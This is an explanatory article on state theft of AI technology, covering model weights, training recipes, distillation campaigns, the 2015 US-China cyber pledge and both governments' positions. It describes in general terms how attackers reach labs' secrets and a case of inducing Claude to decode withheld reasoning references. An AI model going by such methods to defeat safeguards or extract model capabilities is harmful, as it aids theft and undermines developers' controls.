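# Norms and agreements against state theft of commercial AI technology

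## What states can steal from AI companies, and what they have promised

State theft of commercial AI technology occurs when a government, or someone acting on its behalf, takes models, methods or other secrets that belong to an AI company. Governments have spied on foreign businesses for centuries, but their promises to stop are recent and few. In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal business secrets by hacking to benefit their own companies, and that November the G20, a forum of large economies, endorsed the same rule. The promise followed disputes in industries such as metals, solar panels and nuclear power. The AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell did not exist then, and nobody has settled whether the rule covers them or whether it could protect them if it did.

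### Weights, recipes and outputs

An AI model of this kind is physically a very large file of numbers. Engineers start with random numbers, feed the model text and other data, and repeatedly make small adjustments to the numbers until the model's output comes close to what they want. The numbers stay fixed after training and are called the model's weights. A 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute, described weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training may occupy thousands of chips for months, but copying the weights takes no longer than copying any other file of that size. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't cut off their access, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. RAND calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, so a model can lose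 that label as newer ones appear.

The training recipe consists of the data the engineers chose and how they cleaned it, the settings they used, the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, and the code that keeps thousands of chips working together. A thief needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it. But a good method can go into every later model the thief builds, whereas the owner of stolen weights will probably have a better model within months. Recipes are also easier to carry off than weights, because part of one may fit on a page or in an engineer's memory.

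A rival can also learn a lot from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), records the replies, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights, not the teacher's, and approximates the teacher's behaviour most closely on the kinds of questions the developer asked. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, are especially useful because the student can imitate the method as well as the result.

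Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and this is uncontroversial. The dispute is over using false accounts to distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. Even then, the law is unclear. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* calls it an open question whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets.

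### How thieves get at them

In his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith urged government and AI companies to organise against hacking, compromised insiders and large-scale distillation.

A hacker usually starts with an employee's password, a supplier's software, or a "zero-day" (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about), then works towards the servers that hold the model's weights and sends the file out. Some defences rely on that file being large. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, caps the bandwidth of outgoing data and requires two people to approve any access to weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of a company document by the security blog rud.is. A bandwidth cap slows a theft and gives monitors longer to notice it, but it does much less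 to protect a recipe, which may be no bigger than an email attachment.

Insiders already have the access that hackers must gain. In the best-known case, Google engineer Leon Ding took more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential AI documents while quietly setting up his own business in China. Feith told the committee that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The documents covered the chips and software Google uses to train and run its models, so they belong with the recipes. Contractors can be insiders too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few workers at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. The contractors could use the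 model but did not reach its weights, and no report links them to a state.

Distillation requires only accounts, without a break-in or an accomplice. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories gain access through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and spread the requests among them. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. For comparison, rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful from roughly 10,000 transcripts, provided that the model trained on them also improves at coding, hacking or biology.

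Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning and instead returns a coded reference, which later requests can use to look the reasoning up. Anthropic found that in the same campaigns Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, got around this defence by saving the references, opening a fresh session and inducing Claude to turn them back into text. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing the weights outright to become comparatively attractive as identity checks and other measures make distillation more expensive.

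### Kinds of spying

A trade secret is business information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A bakery's recipe qualifies while the baker keeps it locked away, but not after the baker prints it on the bag. Unpublished weights and training methods easily fit this definition, while answers that a company sells to the public fit it poorly.

Commercial espionage is a state's theft of company secrets to give its own companies a competitive advantage. For example, an intelligence service might copy a foreign carmaker's battery design and give it to a carmaker at home.

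Economic espionage, in ordinary usage, is broader and covers any spying on economic matters, including spying to inform policymakers. For example, a government commits economic espionage if it reads a foreign trade delegation's email to learn the lowest tariff the delegation will accept, even if it passes nothing to a company.

National-security intelligence is secret information that a government collects to inform or protect itself, for instance by bugging a foreign defence ministry to learn whether an invasion is coming. States do not renounce this kind of spying, even against companies. An intelligence service may steal a radar design from the manufacturer so that its country's pilots can evade the radar.

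US criminal law uses "economic espionage" more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, it means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body that it controls. Reading the trade delegation's email would not normally count. Prosecutors do not have to show that the foreign government ordered the theft, so the Ding verdict does not prove that Beijing did.

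Politicians use the term "economic espionage" more loosely than the statute does. The term covers much that the statute does not in the title of *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript of a 25 June hearing. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the hearing about a campaign that combines hacking and human spies with academic collaboration and commercial investment, as Magnier reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026). Such collaboration and investment are often legal.

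### Kinds of promise

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties in international law. One example, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, requires its parties to pass criminal laws against specified acts. The United States has ratified it, but China has not signed it, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015).

A political commitment is a promise that leaders make without taking on a legal duty. A government that breaks one can lose trust or face retaliation, but the other side has no case to take to court. The 2015 understanding is a political commitment, even though many writers call it an agreement.

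A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. Treaties and political commitments can express a norm or help to create one, but if states sign a text and carry on as before, they have made a promise and hardly established a norm. Rivals sometimes follow tacit rules, which are limits they have never agreed to in words. A "no-theft pledge" is any commitment by a state not to steal AI models or the secrets behind them. No such pledge written specifically for AI is in force between the United States and China.

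To accuse a state of breaking any of these commitments, a government needs attribution: it must establish who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Investigators compare the attackers' tools, servers, working hours and choice of victims with those in earlier cases. They may then be able to identify a group, and sometimes named people or an employer. Linking the intrusion to a government is usually harder, because engineers at a private company may be working for their employer, for officials, or for an employer whose conduct officials tolerate. Announcing the result is a separate, political decision, because publishing the evidence can reveal how the accuser obtained it.

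### What is publicly known

On 21 July 2026 several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee about threats to the United States, including AI espionage. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, and described Chinese efforts to embed spies and researchers in American firms. These are informed judgements about motive and opportunity. In the article's account, no witness described a state taking a frontier model. Feith's testimony mentions a stolen frontier model only in an imagined crisis over Taiwan.

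As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a company may not notice the theft when the original weights remain in place, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The defences are not strong enough to make such a theft implausible. RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale, and the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. That level keeps out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. Yet Anthropic itself said in an August report that its security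 is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new zero-days, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. Part of the reason is that better protection could slow development. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the *Financial Times* that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

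The public evidence on distillation is much fuller, though it comes largely from the accusers. Just Security traces the allegations back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface. Anthropic attributes its 2026 cases "with high confidence" to named Chinese laboratories and details account numbers and techniques. However, it relies on its own logs and has a commercial interest in the outcome. It blames companies and does not claim that the Chinese state directed them. The US government has gone further, first in a White House memo that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April, and then in a September advisory that names six firms. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel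 agencies warn* (2026), the advisory says the firms acted "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. Being aware of the activity falls well short of directing it, and "likely" is an intelligence judgement that no court has tested. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

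In a less noticed case, Anthropic describes hackers who used Claude in their operations and whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. They stole a complete proprietary software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The victims were in the drone business and were not frontier AI companies, and the hackers' other targets suggest a military purpose connected with the war in Ukraine. Still, this is closer to state theft of commercial AI technology than anything made public about the weights of a large model.

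The Ding case is the only one of these that has ended in a verdict.

### Chronology, 2014–2026

- 19 May 2014: The United States indicts five Chinese military hackers over intrusions at six American entities, the first such charges against a state actor, as Rollins and colleagues record.
- 1 April 2015: President Obama signs an order that allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets by hacking.
- 24–25 September 2015: Obama and Xi Jinping reach the 2015 understanding during Xi's state visit.
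- November 2015: G20 leaders endorse the same rule at their summit in Antalya, Turkey.
- January 2026: A US jury convicts Leon Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft.
- February 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models.
- 23 April 2026: A White House memo accuses mainly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation.
- 8 September 2026: Three US security agencies name six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation.
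- 4 December 2026: The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to state hackers.

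## The view that spying for companies can be banned while spying for the state goes on

The United States admits that it spies on foreign companies. Its officials renounce only giving the results to American companies to help them beat foreign competitors. On this view, an American agency may steal a Chinese phone maker's pricing plans to find out whether Beijing subsidises it, but may not pass the plans to an American phone maker bidding against it. The 2015 understanding depends on this difference in purpose and recipient, since the theft itself is the same in both cases.

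### From policy to presidential order

In October 1994 Congress set up a commission to review the role of American intelligence agencies after the Cold War. In *The Role of Intelligence*, a chapter of its 1996 report, the commission defined "industrial espionage" as obtaining trade secrets for the benefit of American companies, and wrote that American agencies were not tasked with it. The commission strongly supported the ban because the agencies' job was to provide "support to the Government, not to the private sector".

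The commission still wanted the agencies to study foreign economies and support trade negotiators. It also approved of the agencies telling the State and Commerce departments when they learned that a foreign firm was bribing its way to a contract, so that the departments could complain to the government concerned. American firms did not receive their competitors' secrets, but according to the commission, such complaints had won them billions in contracts over three years, and several friendly governments objected to the practice.

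President Obama put the ban into a published order in January 2014, some months after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), began leaking the agency's documents. Under the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), usually called PPD-28, agencies could collect foreign trade secrets only for the national security of the United States or its allies and partners, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. Under a footnote, "certain economic purposes", such as identifying breaches of sanctions or trade rules, do not count as seeking a competitive advantage. The directive covers only signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic data, so it does not apply to a CIA officer who recruits an engineer at a foreign firm. The policy that the commission described, however, covered all clandestine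 collection.

President Biden revoked most of PPD-28 in October 2022 through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022). The commercial ban is now in Executive Order 14086, the White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), which repeats it almost word for word. The order also lists twelve legitimate objectives, which leave agencies a lot of room. One allows them to study any entity that a foreign government controls, if the aim is to protect national security. Another allows collection that improves the agencies' own ability to collect. The president can add objectives, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

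Any president can revoke an executive order. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, treated the order as still in force in April 2025 in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (2025). He suspects that the Biden administration included the ban partly to restrain a future president with different views.

### The 2015 pledge, clause by clause

In the 2015 understanding, the United States and China each promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" if the intent was to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The American fact sheet, as quoted in Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?*, matches the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) almost exactly.

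The phrase "conduct or knowingly support" covers a government's own hackers and anyone it knowingly helps, but not a freelance hacker who breaks into a firm and sells what he finds, or a company that spies on a rival without official help. An essay published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warned that the phrase might shift the work from soldiers and intelligence officers to criminal gangs. The two governments also agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime and to curb malicious activity from their territory, but only in ways consistent with their national laws.

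Thefts by corrupt officers are harder to classify. Baker suspects that generals in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, sold stolen secrets to Chinese companies until their hackers were working for the highest bidder. He concedes he may be wrong, but if he is right, state units carried out thefts that the country's leaders may not have known about.

The term "cyber-enabled" leaves the largest gap. A spy who bribes an engineer to photograph a blueprint does not break this promise, and neither does a state-backed investor who buys the whole firm. Brookings predicted that China might move towards both methods, but thought even a move to human spies would help American companies, because such spies are easier to catch than hackers. The text does not define "cyber-enabled", so it is unclear whether the term covers an insider such as Leon Ding, who already had access to the Google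 documents he took.

A less famous sentence from the same summit closes part of this gap. In the economic part of their announcements, the two countries affirmed that states should not "conduct or knowingly support misappropriation of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. The sentence does not mention computers, so it covers the bribed engineer. It appears in the Chinese list and in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) on economic relations. However, affirming that states "should not" do something is weaker than two governments agreeing not to do it, and the hotline and twice-yearly talks the leaders set up dealt with cybercrime. Neither sentence forbids buying a company lawfully, because that is not misappropriation.

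In the pledge, "intellectual property" covers business secrets broadly. It includes "other confidential business information", which would cover a bid or a negotiating position. The pledge does not cover government files, or spying on dissidents and journalists. It also does not define "theft", so it is arguable whether the term covers answers that a rival extracts from an AI model through false accounts.

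Brookings adds that the agreement does not cover companies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, although its wording does not limit the victims to American and Chinese firms. The two governments made the promise to each other, so other governments could not easily invoke it until they had commitments of their own, such as the one the G20 endorsed that November.

The intent clause permits theft for any purpose other than helping companies. A state that copies a jet engine to build better fighters has kept the pledge, even if the victim sells engines only to airlines. As the Observer Research Foundation's essay points out, much of the intellectual property that hackers steal is dual-use, with both military and commercial value. Frontier AI models are also dual-use. The clause concerns the thief's intent and does not mention later use, so an air force could steal a design for itself and give it to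 a manufacturer years later.

Only Obama mentioned this condition when the two leaders spoke to reporters. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he limited the promise to theft "for commercial advantage". Xi, in translation, said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Taken literally, Xi's version would also forbid hacking a weapons maker for its designs. But the Chinese foreign ministry included the condition in the text it published, so Xi was probably summarising.

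### Reasons for drawing the line there

One reason is fairness between companies at home. Taxpayers fund the intelligence agencies, and in *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, an early-1990s article for the CIA's journal, Mark Burton asked whether it was fair to spend their money on enriching a few firms. Officials would also have to choose the firms. If they gave a stolen chip design to one American chipmaker, the others might sue, but if they gave it to every chipmaker, it would be hard to keep secret. An American multinational might also pass the design to its divisions abroad. Baker recalls government lawyers asking in the early 1990s, "Who do we give it to?" He considers this bureaucratic caution more than a legal objection, and favours relaxing the ban.

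Supporters also hope for reciprocity. Burton cites a former intelligence official who feared that foreign services would retaliate by spying more on American companies. Burton himself worried that economic rivalry could lead to armed conflict, because a country that cannot compete has an army and cannot go out of business as a company can. He proposed a treaty in which governments would promise not to spy on one another for commercial gain. Governments would still gather economic intelligence for their own use, perhaps as "an unspoken assumption". About two decades later, Obama and Xi made a similar agreement, but it was not a treaty and covered only hacking.

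The third concern is that spying for companies would harm the intelligence services. Baker quotes Robert Gates, a former CIA director, on an officer who was willing to die for his country "but not for a company". Corruption is a more practical worry, because officers who spy for companies learn how much they could sell secrets for, as Baker thinks the Chinese generals did.

Burton also doubted that commercial spying helps the state that does it, since the Soviet Union stole Western industrial secrets for years and still fell behind. This is weak evidence, because the Soviet Union might have fallen further behind without the stolen secrets.

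### Petrobras and Huawei

Snowden's documents gave outsiders a rare chance to compare the American distinction between spying for companies and spying for the state with what American agencies did. On 8 September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo reported that an NSA manual named Petrobras, Brazil's state-run oil company, as a target. The manual taught new agents how to get into the private computer networks of large companies. *US spied on Brazil's Petrobras, Google* (2013) noted that Globo did not report what the NSA had obtained.

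Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, said that if the report of NSA spying on an oil firm was true, the motive must have been "economic and strategic" and not national security, according to The Register's *Brazilian TV show accuses NSA of spying on oil firm* (2013).

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in a written statement that it was "not a secret" that the United States collected economic information, and argued that policymakers needed it (The Washington Times, 2013). But he denied that the United States stole trade secrets for American companies or gave them intelligence "to enhance their international competitiveness" (FedScoop, *Despite Clapper's defense, countries accuse US of economic espionage*).

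Clapper's account was more careful than what the NSA had said a few weeks earlier. The Register quotes an NSA statement that the Defense Department "does not engage in economic espionage in any domain". That statement is defensible only if "economic espionage" means spying for companies. The term ordinarily also includes spying to inform policymakers, and in that sense Clapper's account contradicts the NSA's statement.

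Globo's report does not show that the United States broke its own rule. A training manual can show that the NSA targeted Petrobras, but not who read the results. Since the Brazilian government controls Petrobras, information about the company is also information about the government. Both an American energy official and an American oil company could have good reason to want Petrobras's production plans.

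In March 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and taken client lists and emails. IEEE Spectrum's *US Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks* dates the operation, code-named Shotgiant, to 2007, while other accounts put the start of the hacking in 2009. The NSA wanted to find any links between Huawei and the Chinese military, and to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment so that it could spy on the people who used it. Shine's *Report says NSA hacked into Huawei servers* lists Iran, Pakistan and Cuba among the customers that interested the NSA.

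Both aims count as national-security intelligence under the American distinction. The NSA also took Huawei's source code, and Techdirt's *Leak Shows NSA Breached Huawei's Internal Servers* argued that a third aim was to stop Huawei winning business from Cisco, its American rival. The commentary offers no document to support this, and the code would have been useful for exploiting Huawei's equipment anyway. American officials denied spying on foreign companies to give American ones a competitive edge, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*.

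Even if the denial is true, American companies may have benefited. American officials saw Huawei as a security threat and had blocked it from making business deals in the United States, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Such decisions help Huawei's competitors, whether or not they are based on stolen emails, and even if no competitor ever sees those emails. The bribery complaints of the 1990s worked similarly, as did the Clinton administration's "advocacy" system. According to Telepolis' *COMINT Impact on International Trade*, that system used intelligence from the CIA and other sources to support American companies' overseas trade. The American rule still lets companies profit when the government acts on secrets it cannot share with them.

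### Whether the line favours the state that drew it

Critics object that a rule based on why a state spies and who receives what it takes suits the United States unusually well. American companies probably have more secrets worth stealing than anyone else's, so a ban protects them most. Baker remarks that this is a good reason for Washington to promote the rule and for other governments to reject it. The ban also restricts the United States relatively little, because its agencies never wanted to spy for companies and the kinds of economic spying they do want remain legitimate.

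The line between spying for the state and spying for companies is also easier to draw in the American economy than in China's. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, observed that the Chinese state controls the most important parts of its economy, so the idea that private companies are illegitimate targets is alien to Chinese leaders. If a Chinese ministry runs an oil company, telling the ministry about a competitor's discoveries amounts to telling the company, which counts as commercial espionage. In the United States, the same intelligence would stay within the government.

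The best reply is that American officials applied the distinction when it went against them. In 2015 they suspected Chinese hackers of stealing data on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. Adam Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, recounts that the Obama administration was careful to distinguish this political spying from industrial theft, and that Clapper said he "kind of salutes them for what they did". If the rule were merely a way to condemn Chinese hacking, American officials would have had an obvious reason to stretch it to cover this theft.

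A rule that serves its author's interests can also be useful to others. Baker calls the ban a wasting asset for the United States, because technological progress elsewhere erodes the American lead every year. But that progress also gives other countries more reason to want the rule, since they have more secrets to protect. A broader ban is not a realistic alternative because, as Burton argued, governments would probably not give up assessing other countries' economies for their own security.

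These replies do not address the problem of proof. A government can usually keep secret why it spied and who received the information. Just after the 2015 summit, Brookings suggested that China might keep hacking American companies and say that it was only collecting economic data and looking for bribery. This would closely resemble the American defence of its own spying, and a foreign government would find it as hard to disprove as Brazil found Clapper's.

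## China's official position on spying, data and intellectual property

Chinese officials publicly deny that the state steals commercial secrets at all, whereas Clapper distinguished the spying the United States does from the spying it renounces. They also say that China is a victim of hacking and that the United States condemns others for what it does itself. This position has hardly changed since 2014, but Chinese companies now own AI technology worth stealing, and in October 2026 the government drafted two sets of rules to protect it.

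### The denial

When the United States indicted five Chinese military hackers in May 2014, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the government, the armed forces and their personnel had never stolen trade secrets online. Xi Jinping repeated the denial in Seattle on 22 September 2015, three days before he and Obama announced the 2015 understanding. He told American business leaders that the Chinese government would not "in whatever form engage in commercial thefts" or encourage anyone else to do so. He also called China a victim of hacking and said that commercial cyber theft and hacking government networks were crimes.

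Xi's promise in Seattle went further than the text the two governments then agreed. The phrase "in whatever form" covers bribing an engineer as well as hacking. Xi also condemned the hacking of governments, which American officials regard as ordinary intelligence work. Taken literally, his words would require China to give up a large part of its foreign spying, and there is no sign that it has. But the promise covered only what the government does and supports, so theft that a company commits on its own initiative, and that officials ignore, does not clearly break it.

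Chinese agencies have since made accusations of their own. In December 2024 CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre, said that hackers it suspected of working for an American intelligence agency had stolen large amounts of trade secrets from two Chinese organisations, one that designs advanced materials and one in energy and digital technology. The announcement did not name any American company that had received the secrets. Under the American distinction, which Chinese officials do not accept as a defence, the thefts could therefore have been legitimate even if CNCERT was right about who carried them out.

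### Where the state ends and the company begins

The American rule depends on a separation between government and companies that does not exist in much of the Chinese economy. The central government owns about a hundred large industrial groups, including the Aero Engine Corporation of China, which develops engines for both fighters and airliners. If an intelligence service gave that company a stolen turbine design, it would be giving it to a state-owned company that is both a military supplier and a commercial manufacturer.

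Commercial and security purposes are just as hard to separate. China's National Security Law, which took effect in July 2015, defines national security to include sustainable economic development. A Chinese official could therefore regard stealing a chip design as a security measure if it frees the country from dependence on imports, while an American official would call it theft for the benefit of Chinese chipmakers. Both could sign the 2015 text and sincerely disagree about whether the theft violated it.

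This explanation fits China's AI industry less well than its oil or aircraft industries, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are private companies. The government still has a lot of influence over them. In July 2026 the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how Chinese companies release their model weights. But even if the government influences what a company exports, it may not direct how the company trains its models.

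Chinese commentators insist that companies are separate from the state when Washington blames Beijing for what Chinese companies do. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused American officials of forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and its military. The Chinese side thus recognizes some line between company and state, and relies on it when it helps a Chinese company.

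### What the official texts forbid

In September 2020 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security, a set of nonbinding principles for other states to endorse. It opposes stealing important data from other states' critical infrastructure, mass surveillance of other states, and backdoors (hidden ways into a product that let its maker take users' data). It also opposes using companies or individuals to obtain data located in another state without that state's permission.

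The last principle was a response to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets American authorities order technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. It would also apply to a spy who persuades an employee of an American AI company to copy model weights, since weights are data and the employee is an individual. It applies less clearly to an intelligence service that breaks into the company's servers itself. The principle on critical infrastructure would cover that break-in only if the AI company counts as critical infrastructure, a term the initiative does not define.

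Unlike the 2015 understanding, these principles apply whether or not the thief means to help a company. They would protect an American weapons maker's data from a spy working through its staff, even if the spy wanted the data purely for defence. However, they do not mention trade secrets or commercial advantage, so they leave out the offence that the 2015 understanding was written to stop.

In its October 2021 paper on rules for cyberspace, China's foreign ministry bases its position on sovereignty, the principle that each state has authority over the networks and data on its territory, and says the United Nations should lead in writing the rules. A government that holds this view can object to any foreign intrusion into those networks, whatever the motive. But the principle does not specify what states should stop doing, and governments that value sovereignty have long spied on one another.

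China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes stealing personal information but has no clause on stealing AI models. It focuses more on access, and objects to technological monopolies and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, chiefly measures like the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Beijing sees the main wrong in international AI as the leading country withholding technology from the rest, and a pledge that only protected that country's secrets would not address this.

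### The defence of distillation

In 2026 the dispute turned to distillation, and China's commerce ministry gave most of the country's responses. American officials had threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for stealing intellectual property. On 27 July the ministry rejected the accusation of theft in a statement carried by Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). It argued that Chinese models had come out very soon after the leading American ones and were ahead in some abilities, naming front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see).

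Neither fact rules out distillation. A developer can distil an older American model while a newer one is in preparation, and it can collect millions of answers in a few days at the rates Anthropic reported. A student model can also beat its teacher at a particular skill if its developer adds good training. The ministry's facts do count against the stronger claim that Chinese companies merely copy, since a company that only imitated another's model would have trouble surpassing it at any skill.

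The ministry gave its fullest defence on 9 September, a day after three American security agencies published their advisory naming Chinese companies. It called distillation "a neutral technical means" that model companies around the world use, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

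The ministry has a good case on distillation itself. Chen and Li point out that the American agencies also accept the technique as legitimate and useful. The agencies object to how Chinese companies got access, which the short English version of the ministry's reply does not address. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), addresses it indirectly. The ministry accuses some American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements, and suggests that Washington's accusations lend official support to these unfair terms.

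This argument is about whether the rules are fair, not whether anyone broke them. Even if the rules are unfair, paying with a stolen card is still wrong. The ministry's legal position is stronger, because it remains unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets at all. But "without legal basis" is too strong if companies used false identities and stolen payment cards, as Anthropic alleges, since these can be offences whether or not the answers are trade secrets.

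The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard. It says that American companies have extensively distilled Chinese models and disclosed this in their own research reports, though it named none of the companies in either statement. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and build on, so an American company usually needs no false account to distil them. The ministry counts this openness in China's favour, arguing that China shares its models while the United States restricts access to its own and calls those who learn from them thieves. That is a fair criticism of American policy for anyone who thinks AI should be shared, but using openly published weights is still different from using false accounts to gain access to a closed model.

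Some of the supporting evidence does not show how Chinese companies trained their models. The July statement cites nearly 200 American start-ups that urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Chen and Li add that Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 consecutive weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. These facts show that the models are useful and popular, and that banning them would hurt American businesses.

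The ministry ended its September reply by saying it was willing to discuss AI with the United States in the intergovernmental dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold. But it said it would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

### The complaint about American spying

Two days later, on 11 September, the ministry accused the United States of spying on Chinese companies. It was responding to Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, who had described Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as legitimate targets for espionage. The ministry called this "the bandit logic of hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). It demanded that the United States stop all espionage against China, including against its companies, and threatened to punish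 offenders under the Counter-Espionage Law.

The ministry said that spying on economic competitors violates international trade rules and norms for protecting intellectual property. According to Xinhua's account, it did not mention the 2015 understanding, the one promise on the subject that Washington made directly to Beijing. This is possibly because the promise would not have helped much, since the ministry did not claim that the CIA meant to pass Chinese secrets to American firms. Citing it would also have invited questions about China's own compliance.

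The ministry's complaint implies a broader rule than the American one, protecting companies from spying by foreign agencies whatever the purpose. Under this rule, the NSA's intrusion into Huawei would be wrong even if the agency wanted only to find links with the Chinese military. A Chinese intrusion into Anthropic to learn whether its models could help an American cyberattack would also be wrong. The rule would be easier to apply than one based on purpose, because an investigator who found a foreign agency inside a company's network would not need to know what the agency did with the files. But neither government shows any sign of accepting this limit on itself.

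The ministry also accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and blurring the boundary between security and economic competition. China's own National Security Law also blurs that boundary by including economic development in security.

### China as an owner of secrets

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed additions to the country's list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing.

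The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Xie and Huang (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the banned group includes AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code, while exporting techniques for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would require a licence. The ban would also cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or central government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

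MOFCOM's first reason for the AI controls was safety, because hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack critical systems. A spokesperson said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the revision as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools that it considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. Analysts whom Global Times consulted said that a further aim was to prevent the outflow of core technology. They explained that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports its own as well.

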